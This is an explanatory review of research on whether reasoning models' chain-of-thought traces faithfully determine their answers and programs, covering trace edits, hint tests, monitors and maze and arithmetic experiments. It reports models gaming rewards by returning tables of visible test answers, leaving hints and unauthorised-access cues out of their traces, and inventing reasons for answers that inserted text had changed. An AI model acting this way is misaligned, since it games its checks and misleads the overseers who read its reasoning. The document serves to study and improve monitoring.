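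Graders missed many errors because they did not check claims against outside evidence. One task was to reset Python's logging system, which records what a program does as it runs. The trace planned to call a function that, according to the documentation, should be called only when the program exits. CaSE gave the trace full marks because each step sounded reasonable. SocREval gave it 4 out of 5 after comparing it with its own answer. This comparison is risky because the grader's answer can contain the same mistake.

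False alarms often came from the way a grader combined its scores for individual steps. CaSE gave full marks to 16 of the 18 steps in a correct trace about a bug-free program. The other two "steps" were section headings, which scored zero, and the whole trace got the lowest rating.

Li and colleagues also tested an ordinary LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini with a simple grading prompt. They measured how often a correct trace received a higher score than a faulty one, where guessing would give 0.5. The judge's results were between 0.50 and 0.54 on the four parts of the benchmark. Their grader, VERA, uses the same model but can search the web to check technical claims, and lowers the score when a trace is too confident about an unclear task. Its results were between 0.64 and 0.72. Without the search, its result on the SWE-bench tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

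GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so a current model may well do better. The benchmark also has a weakness in its code-writing traces, which are the DeepSeek-R1 traces that Zhang and colleagues had labelled. On CoderEval, those labels are identical to the test results, so a grader could get a perfect score on that part by running the tests without reading the reasoning.

CodeRQ-Bench measures whether a judge recognises correct reasoning, not whether it can tell if a program follows its plan. The second task may be easier, because the judge only has to compare the plan with the program. A researcher can test a judge on this second task by swapping programs between traces for the same problem. If one trace settles on a double loop and another on binary search, and each program matches its own trace, swapping the programs produces two mismatched pairs. Both programs can be correct, so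 the judge can't use test results to detect the mismatch. The share of swapped pairs it approves is its rate of missed mismatches, and the share of original pairs it rejects is its rate of false alarms.

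## Testing whether the reasoning determines the program

A program can match its trace perfectly without depending on it, as in the earlier example of the memorised binary-search program. The same model writes both after reading the problem, so the problem may influence each separately.

In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a small coding model a scheduling problem in which the shortest of the waiting tasks runs first. The model planned to put every task into a priority queue, a structure that always returns the smallest item, and its program did so. When the researchers added irregular capital letters to the description, the model planned to simulate the clock instead, and its program did that. This doesn't show whether the plan determined the program, because the change to the prompt could have affected each of them directly.

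Information can travel from the prompt P to the answer A through the trace C, or it can bypass the trace. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) require three properties of a faithful trace:

- Sufficiency: the trace alone leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low. A trace that only restates the problem fails.
- Completeness: for someone who has read the trace, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. A trace fails if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer.
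- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer. The explanation above the memorised program fails.

Researchers test necessity by altering the trace. They test completeness by adding an influence to the prompt and checking whether it appears in the trace. A trace can pass either test and fail the other.

### Measuring the effect of an altered trace

A common measure compares the probability of the original answer before and after the alteration:

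effect = log p(answer | question, trace) − log p(answer | question, altered trace)

An effect of s means that the alteration made the original answer eˢ times less likely. For example, if the answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the effect is log 3, or about 1.1.

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *LIFT*, a method for training models to rely more on their traces. They replaced one step at a time with an irrelevant fact from a similar domain, or cut the trace off at that step. The table gives the average effects for Qwen3-8B without LIFT training, and the equivalent fall in probability in brackets.

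| Alteration | School maths (GSM8K) | Yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a step and let the model continue | 0.58 (1.8 times) | 0.09 (1.1 times) |
| Replace a step and keep all later steps | 0.43 (1.5 times) | 0.07 (1.1 times) |
| Remove the step and everything after it | 3.47 (32 times) | 0.15 (1.2 times) |

On the maths problems, removing the rest of the trace had a far larger effect than replacing a single step, probably because the other steps still contained most of the working after a replacement. Similarly, replacing the words "binary search" in one sentence, but leaving the explanation of smallest endings below it, would show little about whether the reasoning determines the program.

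A fall in probability is hard to interpret because any disruptive text can cause one. Swaroop and colleagues excluded traces with an effect above 8 from their training data because most such traces were incoherent. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, in which each edit implies a specific different answer and only switches to that answer count.

An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because reasoning models often correct a mistake inserted into their trace, and a model that does so has still used the trace. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took maths, science and logic problems that nine models had solved, altered each model's own trace at one of five points, and let the model continue. They used alterations such as paraphrases, random characters and false facts.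 In most conditions the models still reached the right answer almost every time, and phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" were central to the recovery.

Programs raise a further difficulty. The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so it depends on variable names as well as on the method. If the original trace calls the record of smallest endings "tails" and the altered trace calls it "ends", a program that uses "tails" becomes less likely even though the method is the same. The researcher should therefore add up the probabilities of all programs that use the method:

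p(method | problem, trace) = Σ p(program | problem, trace)

It is impossible to list all those programs, but sampling gives an estimate of the effect. If 46 of 50 sampled programs use binary search with the original trace and 4 of 50 do so with the altered one, the estimated effect is log(0.92 / 0.08), or about 2.4.

### Swapping the algorithm in the running example

A test on the longest increasing subsequence could go as follows:

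1. Use the version with n up to 2,000, where the double loop and binary search both pass. The model then has no good reason to reject either method.
2. Sample traces from the model and keep those that settle on binary search.
3. Cut each trace just before the passage that chooses binary search.
4. Insert a passage of similar length and style that chooses the quadratic recurrence.
5. Let the model finish the trace and write the program.
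6. Have someone who has not seen the trace identify the program's method, by reading and timing it.

The cut has to come before any draft of the code, or the model can copy the draft. This may be hard to do in a long trace. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) gives an example in which a model generated 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a 12-line solution of 103 tokens. A trace of that length may mention binary search several times before the model chooses it, so the researcher also has to check the text before the cut for earlier mentions.

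Two controls show how much of the change is due to the swap. In the first, the researcher inserts a paraphrase of the original binary-search passage, because wording that isn't the model's own can affect it even when the content is the same. Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing a trace lowered accuracy. In the second, the researcher inserts nothing and lets the model continue from the cut, which shows how often it would have chosen the double loop anyway.

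The possible results have different meanings:

| Rest of the trace after the swap | Program | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the quadratic recurrence | Double loop | The program followed the altered trace |
| Keeps the quadratic recurrence | Binary search | The trace did not determine the method |
| Returns to binary search | Binary search | Unclear, because the model revised its plan |
| Returns to binary search | Double loop | The program followed the inserted passage, not the final plan |

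The researcher can resolve the unclear case by ending the trace right after the inserted passage, so the model must write the program without revising its plan. If 45 of 50 programs then use the double loop, compared with 5 of 50 after the paraphrase, the swap has changed the method in about 80% of cases, with a margin of error of 12 percentage points.

This result would show that the trace can influence the program, but not that the model chose its original method while writing the trace. A further test is to cut the trace off before it names any method and have the model write the program immediately. If nearly all the programs use binary search, the model favoured that method before it wrote the explanation, even if a different explanation can override the preference.

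Repeating the swap with n up to 200,000 makes the double loop too slow, so this version tests whether the model checks the plan against the limits. Returning to binary search shows that it did. If it keeps the double loop, its program will fail the tests, and the reason will be visible in the trace.

Swaps of this kind do steer models in other settings. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) paired the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different action. When the inserted part covered about 90% of the other trace, the model's preferred action matched the inserted reasoning in 68.9% of 396 pairs. In control pairs, where both decisions had led to the same action, the figure was 98.5%. This is evidence that the reasoning strongly influences the action but does not fully determine it.

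### The closest experiments on code

No published study appears to have replaced the algorithm in a reasoning model's own trace with a different one and recorded which algorithm the model's program then used, though three experiments come close.

In *Poison Valleys*, Skarich (2026) gave models faulty Python code with an explanation of the bug and a plan for the repair. Either the explanation or the plan contained a plausible mistake. One task was a shortest-path search from several depots, in which some roads are open only to routes from particular depots. The program has to track routes from each depot separately, because the cheapest route to a junction may come from a depot whose routes cannot continue. One wrong plan was to find the cheapest routes first and only then discard those that break the rules. The other task was to let an on-disk queue return several items in a single operation.

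| Task | Failures with wrong explanation, correct plan | Failures with correct explanation, wrong plan |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | 59 of 270 (21.9%) | 145 of 265 (54.7%) |
| Shortest paths | 101 of 189 (53.4%) | 156 of 188 (83.0%) |

After Skarich gave both conditions the same mix of models and mistakes, the differences were 32 and 29 percentage points. Different mistakes also tended to break different requirements, so the programs probably took specific content from the plans rather than just being worse in general. But the plans were in the prompt, where a model may treat them as instructions, and a model that follows a user's plan can still ignore the one in its own trace. The main measure is also limited, because it records whether a program fails, and a program can fail without using the method in the wrong plan.

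In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) altered what models had written. In one task, the model listed the value of each variable in a short Python function, step by step, and then predicted the function's output. The researchers changed a value in a correct list, or corrected a wrong list, and asked for the output again. Because the steps are deterministic, each edited list implies exactly one output.

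| Model | Output matched the model's own list | Output matched the edited list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 60% | 47% |

Qwen3-235B agreed with its own list more often than any of the other 11 models, but it followed the edited list least often. A test of agreement alone would have ranked it as the most faithful. Somov and colleagues suggest that models with stronger coding skills can work out the result directly from the function. That is sensible when an edit has introduced an error, so following the edited list less often is not necessarily a fault. The researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, and the models predicted outputs without writing programs.

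The full swap could reuse materials from *Correct Is Not Enough*. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) made flawed versions of reference traces for 3,000 coding problems, some with the wrong algorithm or an infeasible running time. They also had one model write a trace and a second, fixed model turn it into a program. They wanted to train better planners, and they measured how much a trace raised the second model's success rate, not how often its program used the wrong algorithm from a flawed trace.

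### Planting a hint in the prompt

Hint tests work without editing the trace. The researcher asks the model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint probably influenced the model, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions it.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, using multiple-choice questions. Some hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion, while others were messages that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models used a hint, it appeared in 25% of Claude's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it,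 so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings their traces mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. The traces often contained arguments for the wrong answer instead.

Anthropic acknowledges that the questions were easy enough to answer without a reasoning trace, and Shah and Farquhar expect traces to be unfaithful on such questions. When the researchers trained Claude on difficult maths and coding problems, it mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

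*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which answered 498 questions with and without hints in 41,832 runs. Young's comparison of keyword searches with LLM judges used the traces from these runs. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts for each type of hint.

| Hint | Switched answers | Trace acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% |
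| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Answer expected by the automatic grader | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses per token explained only about 7% of the variation between models.

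DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young gives three likely reasons: more explicit hints, a judge with a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. The rate from a hint test therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model. Some answer switches may also have been due to chance, since Young compared a single run with each hint to a single run without it.

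Young also ran separate keyword searches on the traces and on the final answers that users see. About 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A researcher who can read only the final answers would miss most of these mentions.

### Incomplete and unfaithful traces

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to this use of hints. They argue that a short text can't list everything that influenced a large parallel computation, so a trace may leave out the hint and still reflect the rest of the reasoning. The standard hint test classified at least 80% of traces from three small models as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava then ran other tests on those traces.

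One test replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. With the professor hint, it changed in about 20–40% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B, but mostly in less than 20% for the other two models. Another test trained the model to forget one step of the trace and checked whether its direct answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that could be examined contained a step that changed the direct answer when forgotten.

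They also sampled each question 128 times and calculated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. If n samples switched to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the professor hint, this reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. For hints in metadata, or black squares that marked the answer, more samples made almost no difference.

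Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness. But if traces ever mention the hint, the chance of at least one mention rises with k. If every trace mentioned the hint with the same probability p, then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.9 would give p ≈ 13%. The average is somewhat higher if p varies between questions, but someone who reads one trace could still see no mention of the hint most of the time. The other tests support their argument better, though the results vary widely between models.

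The distinction is useful for code. Suppose someone adds the label "binary search" to the running example, and the model derives binary search from the input limits in its trace without mentioning the label. If the model uses the double loop when the label is absent, the label influenced the choice and the trace is incomplete. The program may still depend on every step of the derivation, which is enough for someone looking for a bug but not for a monitor checking whether the model used a leaked solution.

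### Inserting thoughts into the trace

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, altered models' reasoning traces and then asked the models about the influence of the changes. They asked three reasoning models for lists with a predictable item, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always includes Einstein. They inserted a sentence into the trace telling the model to leave the item out. Some sentences gave a plausible reason, and others gave an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. Afterwards they asked the model why it had not mentioned the item.

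| Model | Item still listed: extreme / plausible reason | Inserted reason disclosed: extreme / plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% / 43.6% | 5.1% / 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% / 7.1% | 17.9% / 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% / 13.9% | 1.0% / 14.2% |

Without the insertion, the item appeared in more than 99% of lists, so the inserted text changed the answers. Explanations that did not mention the inserted text usually gave a made-up reason instead, such as including a range of scientific fields.

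The disclosure rates seem to cover all 30,000 altered runs, including runs where the item stayed on the list and the model had nothing to explain. If none of the runs that kept the item counted as disclosure, DeepSeek-R1's rate among lists that left the item out would be 35.3 / 56.4, or about 63%, for plausible reasons, but still only about 7% for extreme reasons.

A direct instruction to leave out one name is also easier to follow than a different algorithm, so the effect may differ in size for code. The disclosure result is more directly useful, because a programmer who asks a model why it chose a double loop may get an invented reason even when the real one is in the reasoning trace.

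### Test-answer tables behind ordinary debugging

Jia and colleagues studied a coding shortcut that models learned during training. They gave Gemma3-4B and Gemma3-12B, two small open models, faulty programs for contest problems along with some visible tests. The models had to return repaired programs, but the reward depended only on passing the visible tests. They could therefore earn it either by fixing the program or by returning a table of the visible tests' answers.

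In the published example, the program has to decide whether a small pattern occurs in a larger grid. The faulty version reads the pattern incorrectly and has an off-by-one error in its search. The prompt includes eight visible tests and an instruction not to store their answers in a table. After standard training, the model wrote repeatedly in its trace that the code did not handle unusual inputs such as an empty list, then proposed sliding a window across the grid to compare each part with the pattern. Nothing in the trace indicated that the model's program would instead compare the input with each of the eight tests and return the stored answer.

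During training, the pass rate on visible tests quickly approached 100%, while the rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. Programs with tables became more common over the same period. With standard training, the reasoning traces "almost never" contained the table.

Jia and colleagues tried four changes to the training, aiming to make the program depend on the trace more than on the prompt. Each changed only how the model's weights were updated, and left the reward and the sampled attempts the same.

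| Training method | Change to the weight update | Table visible in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | Almost never |
| Update Mask | The program's tokens cannot draw on the prompt directly | Much more often |
| Gradient Mask | They can, but the model does not learn from that direct link | Almost never |
| CoT Gradient | Only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the weight changes | Much more often, and most consistently |
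| FACT | A deliberate distortion makes the model's representation of the prompt less reliable | Much more often |

A program that stores the test answers has to get them from the prompt. If training weakens the direct route from the prompt to the program, the model has to copy the answers into the trace first, where a monitor can see them. This explanation fits three of the methods. Gradient Mask also targets the direct route but fails, so the details of the update also matter.

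The rates in the results table come from searching the traces for patterns of table code, so they count drafts of the shortcut rather than explicit statements that the model was using it. An LLM judge that looked for any disclosure of the strategy gave similar results. With CoT Gradient, the traces disclosed the strategy for nearly all programs that used a table. The larger model showed the same pattern under every method.

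A model may write a table in its trace without using it to produce the program. Jia and colleagues tested how much the answer depends on the trace in a separate arithmetic task. They changed the value of a hint, either in the prompt or in the trace, and compared how far each change shifted the answer. With standard training, the prompt came to influence the answer more than the trace did. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the trace had roughly as much influence as the prompt, or more.

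For the code task they used a less direct measure. Let g_t be the sensitivity of the answer's loss (how poorly the model predicts the answer) to a small change in the representation of token t. The trace's share of the total sensitivity is

Σ g_t over the trace / Σ g_t over the prompt, trace and answer

Update Mask and FACT gave the largest shares. Jia and colleagues checked the measure against hint tests on two models, whose traces mentioned the hints in 89.4% and 54.3% of cases. The measure ranked the models correctly, but two models are a small sample, and the researchers describe it as a diagnostic and not a definitive causal test. An equivalent of their arithmetic test would be to change one stored answer in the trace from "Yes" to "No" and see whether the program changes to match.

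The benefit also extended to hints that were absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary maths problems and then gave it wrong hints. When the model trained with CoT Gradient followed a hint, its reasoning trace contained some sign of the hint about 90% of the time. With standard training, this rate fell as training went on. The two versions were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints about equally often.

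None of the four changes stopped the models from using tables. A monitor could have found these tables without the trace by searching the program for the visible test inputs. Shortcuts that are difficult to recognise in the code would be harder to detect. It is also uncertain how often larger models hide such shortcuts. The stronger model that Baker and colleagues monitored often stated its plan to cheat, while these small models almost never did after standard training.

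## Checking traces step by step where the algorithm is known

People and LLM judges often disagree about whether a trace is sound. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small models on tasks where the correct working follows fixed rules, so a program can check every step of every trace. Because they also create the training data, they know everything the model has seen and can deliberately corrupt the traces to test how much their content matters.

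This setting is less realistic because the models are trained on only one task, mainly by imitating traces in a fixed notation. A commercial reasoning model is first trained on a vast amount of human writing, and its traces contain abandoned approaches and changes of direction that a simple checker can't follow. A checker also measures only the validity of a trace, not its faithfulness.

### A* search and the maze checker

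*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained models to find a path between two cells of a 30×30 maze. Each training example contained a maze, a log of the steps the A* search algorithm took to solve it, and the path A* found.

A* keeps two lists. The open list holds cells that it has found but not yet explored, and the closed list holds cells that it has explored. It ranks the open cells by

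f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to cell n, and h(n) is an estimate of the steps left. Here the estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. At each turn, A* moves the open cell with the smallest f to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. If a neighbour is already there and the new route to it is shorter, A* updates its g. The search ends when the goal moves to the closed list. With this estimate, the resulting path is always a shortest one.

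Suppose a 3×3 grid has a wall at (1,0), between the start at (0,0) and the goal at (2,0).

| Cell moved to the closed list | g + h = f | Cells added to the open list |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 + 2 = 2 | (0,1) with f = 4 |
| (0,1) | 1 + 3 = 4 | (1,1) with f = 4, (0,2) with f = 6 |
| (1,1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | (2,1) with f = 4, (1,2) with f = 6 |
| (2,1) | 3 + 1 = 4 | (2,0) with f = 4, (2,2) with f = 6 |
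| (2,0), the goal | 4 + 0 = 4 | |

The path goes up to (0,1), across to (2,1) and down to the goal. A* never explores the top row, because those cells have a higher f. In the training logs, "create 1 1 c2 c2" means A* adds (1,1) to the open list with g = 2 and h = 2, and "close 1 1 c2 c2" means it moves (1,1) to the closed list.

The checker replays a model's log with its own open and closed lists. It rejects the log if it can't parse it, or if the log enters a wall, creates a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, closes a cell twice, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. The log must also close the goal and imply the same path as the model's answer. In the example, a log that closed (2,1) straight after (0,1) would fail, because (2,1) was not yet on the open list.

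The published list of errors doesn't include exploring cells in the wrong order, so a trace with (0,2) explored before (1,1) would apparently pass, although A* would never explore them in that order. Valmeekam and colleagues also accept paths that aren't the shortest. A "valid" trace in their study is therefore a legal search, but not necessarily an A* search.

### Correct paths with invalid traces

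The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random weights. Some trained on 500,000 mazes made with Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops. Others trained on 500,000 mazes made as in the earlier Searchformer project, with walls placed at random on 30–50% of the cells. The researchers tested every model on 1,000 new mazes from each of five generators, including these two. Of the other three, Kruskal's algorithm and randomised depth-first search also make mazes without loops, and the drunkard's walk carves out open, cave-like spaces.

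The table shows the percentage of mazes each model solved and, in brackets, the percentage of those solutions that came with a valid trace. Each column heading names the mazes and traces a model learned from. The models marked "swapped" learned from mazes paired with traces from other mazes, and none of the traces they produced was valid.

| Test mazes | Wilson, no traces | Wilson, correct | Wilson, swapped | Searchformer, correct | Searchformer, swapped |
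|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 |
| Drunkard's walk | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 |
| Searchformer | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 |

When tested on the type of maze they were trained on, the models that learned from correct traces gave an invalid trace with 2.3% of correct paths on Wilson mazes and 18.9% on Searchformer mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a valid trace does not reliably predict a correct path. That conclusion is too strong for the Wilson model on Wilson mazes, where a correct path almost always came with a valid trace.

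The link between correct solutions and valid traces weakened on longer searches. In a separate experiment, a model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A* logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 87.9% of those solutions had valid traces. It solved 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and only 51.8% of those solutions had valid traces.

On 8.2% of mazes across the five test sets, the Wilson model produced a log that followed every rule but implied a different path from the one in its answer. In these cases, the model cannot simply have read its answer off the log.

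Trace length was also a poor guide to difficulty. The rank correlation between the length of the Wilson model's traces and the length of A*'s was 0.98 on Wilson mazes but 0.02 on Searchformer mazes. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), members of the same group attribute length to how far a problem is from the training data. They gave the Wilson model 100 grids with nothing between the start and the goal. It solved five of them and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

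### Traces from the wrong maze

The researchers made the swapped training sets by shuffling the logs between mazes, so each example contained one maze, the log of a search through a different maze, and the correct path for the first maze. The swapped models matched or beat the correct-trace models on almost every test and did far better than a model trained without traces. The largest gaps were on drunkard's-walk and Searchformer mazes, where the swapped Searchformer model was 33 points ahead. If models learned to solve mazes by learning A*, the swap should have made them much worse.

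A second pair of Searchformer models, trained from different random starting weights, gave the same ordering on all five tests, though the gap on drunkard's-walk mazes shrank to about 22 points. In an experiment on 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy first fell as the share of swapped logs rose, then recovered until it matched or exceeded the accuracy with correct logs. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistent traces matter more than correct ones.

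Part of the swapped model's advantage may simply come from correct logs being harder to write. The correct-trace Searchformer model produced a log that the checker couldn't parse on 31% of test mazes, compared with 4% for the swapped model. A model whose log breaks down may never give a path, and this is less likely to happen if the model has learned to write a generic log unrelated to the maze.

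The researchers then trained the models further with reinforcement learning on 10,000 new mazes. All of them became more accurate on familiar mazes, and the swapped Wilson model reached 99.5% without writing any valid traces. Among the models trained on correct traces, the Wilson model's share of solutions with valid traces stayed at 97–98%, while the Searchformer model's share fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

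The Searchformer model produced fewer correct paths with valid traces after reinforcement learning than before it, so the growing number of correct paths can't alone explain the falling share with valid traces. Multiplying that share by the percentage of mazes solved gives the percentage of all mazes with both a correct path and a valid trace. It was 45.6% before reinforcement learning, 53.8% halfway through and 38.7% at the end, while the percentage solved rose from 56.2% to 82.4% and then 89.1%. Rewarding correct answers therefore improved the traces for a while and then made them worse.

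### Arithmetic problems with a known solution

Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems that records which quantities each answer depends on. All its arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. In one example, each manatee has 18 of one organ, and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs there are in the marsh:

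manatees in the marsh = 3 + 18 = 21

glands per manatee = 21

organs per manatee = 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16

organs in the marsh = 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14

The problem also gives a number of walruses, which doesn't affect the answer. The problem counts as five operations because stating or copying a value counts as one.

The checker verifies that the trace parses, that it uses only quantities it has already defined, that the sums are right and that the last step gives the requested quantity. It also compares each step's inputs with those the problem prescribes, so adding 18 to the number of manatees instead of the number of glands would be an error, even though both numbers are 21.

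The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on problems with up to 15 operations. The researchers tested them on 4,096 problems at each of several higher operation counts. When the training traces were all correct, accuracy fell from 98.8% at 15 operations to 58.0% at 23. The share of correct answers with invalid traces rose from 0.5% to 31.6% (750 of 2,376).

Of those 750 traces, 352 did not parse, often because of a small slip such as an undefined symbol, and 14 broke the rules for defining quantities. None contained an arithmetic error. The other 384 looked sound and failed only when the checker compared them with the problem, nearly always because a step used the wrong input. The answer usually survived by coincidence:

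| What happened after a step used the wrong input | Traces with 23 operations |
|---|---|
| The wrong input gave the same value as the right one | 234 |
| The model later multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
| The wrong value affected later steps, but the answer still matched | 20 |
| The model never used the wrong value again | 4 |

A trace can also reach a correct value through an invalid step when computing the longest increasing subsequence. In the list 4, 9, 5, 7, 2, 6, the longest increasing subsequence ending at 7 is 4, 5, 7, which has length 3. A trace would also get 3 if it appended 7 to the subsequence 4, 9, even though 9 is larger than 7.

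Such coincidences are common in iGSM because each value is one of only 23 numbers and is often zero. A task with a wider range of numbers would probably have fewer correct answers with invalid traces, so the 31.6% rate reflects the task as much as the model. The rate may also depend on how well the model has learned. iGSM's developers reported a correct answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of problems with 23 operations, while Puduppully and colleagues, using the same recipe, got 39.7%. Training for twice as long raised their result only to 41.3%.

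### Leaving out what the question doesn't need

The models trained on correct traces almost never calculated irrelevant quantities. The iGSM paper presents this as evidence that the models plan which quantities they need, but the training traces never contained irrelevant quantities. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

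They also asked the original model a different question about the same text. Every training question had been about the last quantity in the chain of dependencies, so a model could look selective by working towards the end of the chain. On problems generated with 20 operations, changing the question raised the share of correct answers that included unnecessary steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. When the text contained more irrelevant information, the same change raised the share from 1.3% to 9.6%. At least 89% of the unnecessary quantities belonged to the chain for the original question.

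Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a minimal trace is not evidence of planning. Their result shows a habit left over from training, but more than 90% of correct answers still had no unnecessary steps after the question changed, so the model must have been adapting to the new question most of the time.

### Swapped and shuffled traces in arithmetic

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on swapped traces, and ran the scrambling experiment described earlier on different shares of each trace. They shuffled all the tokens from the first sentences and left the rest unchanged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

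| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

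Scrambling 10% of the sentences barely reduced performance, even though it affected about 21% of the tokens, because the researchers always scrambled whole sentences. The model learned to begin each trace with a scrambled block and then continue normally, so none of its traces was valid.

The model still seems to have stored intermediate results in the scrambled block, even though people can't read it. In one published trace from the 30% version, two of the readable steps take the values 13 and 22 from the block, and both values are correct. In another, the model uses 5 where it needs 14, and the mistake leads to a wrong answer.

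Swapped traces, by contrast, contain nothing about the problem. In two published examples, the model wrote almost the same three lines about canned peas and canned broth for a problem about sharks and a problem about newts, and answered both correctly. The model trained on swapped traces scored 82% overall, but nearly half of the test problems had four operations or fewer, and it solved almost all of those. It solved 37% of problems with ten operations and 16–20% of those with 15 or more. The model trained without any traces did slightly better at every level in the table, so there is no sign that the swapped traces helped.

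### Why the mazes and the arithmetic disagree

Swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10% to 83% and generalised well to some unfamiliar mazes. In arithmetic, they were slightly worse than no traces, and the models failed on any problem longer than those in training.

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of unfamiliar problem make different demands. The new mazes have a different layout but fit in the same 30×30 grid. The harder arithmetic problems need more serial computation, meaning steps that depend on the results of earlier ones. For instance, the number of organs in the marsh depends on the number per manatee, which depends on the number of glands.

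The necessity argument applies here too. It rests on the limit to how much serial computation a transformer can do without writing anything down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the length of the longest computation that doesn't pass through readable intermediate steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) explains that this length is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer. With a correct trace, the model can get around the limit by writing down results and reading them back later, but a swapped trace doesn't allow this because it contains no results for the current problem.

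The arithmetic scores fit this explanation well. The swapped model and the model without traces both solve nearly every problem with up to four operations, and their accuracy falls in a similar way beyond that.

The explanation holds for mazes only if a model can find a long path without a long chain of dependent steps. This is possible in principle, because a model that knows which cells are one step apart can combine these facts to find which are two steps apart, then four, then eight. Ten rounds of doubling are enough for all 900 cells. Valmeekam and colleagues did not examine how their models found the paths, so it is unknown whether the models do anything like this. The form of the answer may also help, because a model can work out some of a path while writing its sequence of cells, whereas an arithmetic answer is a single number.

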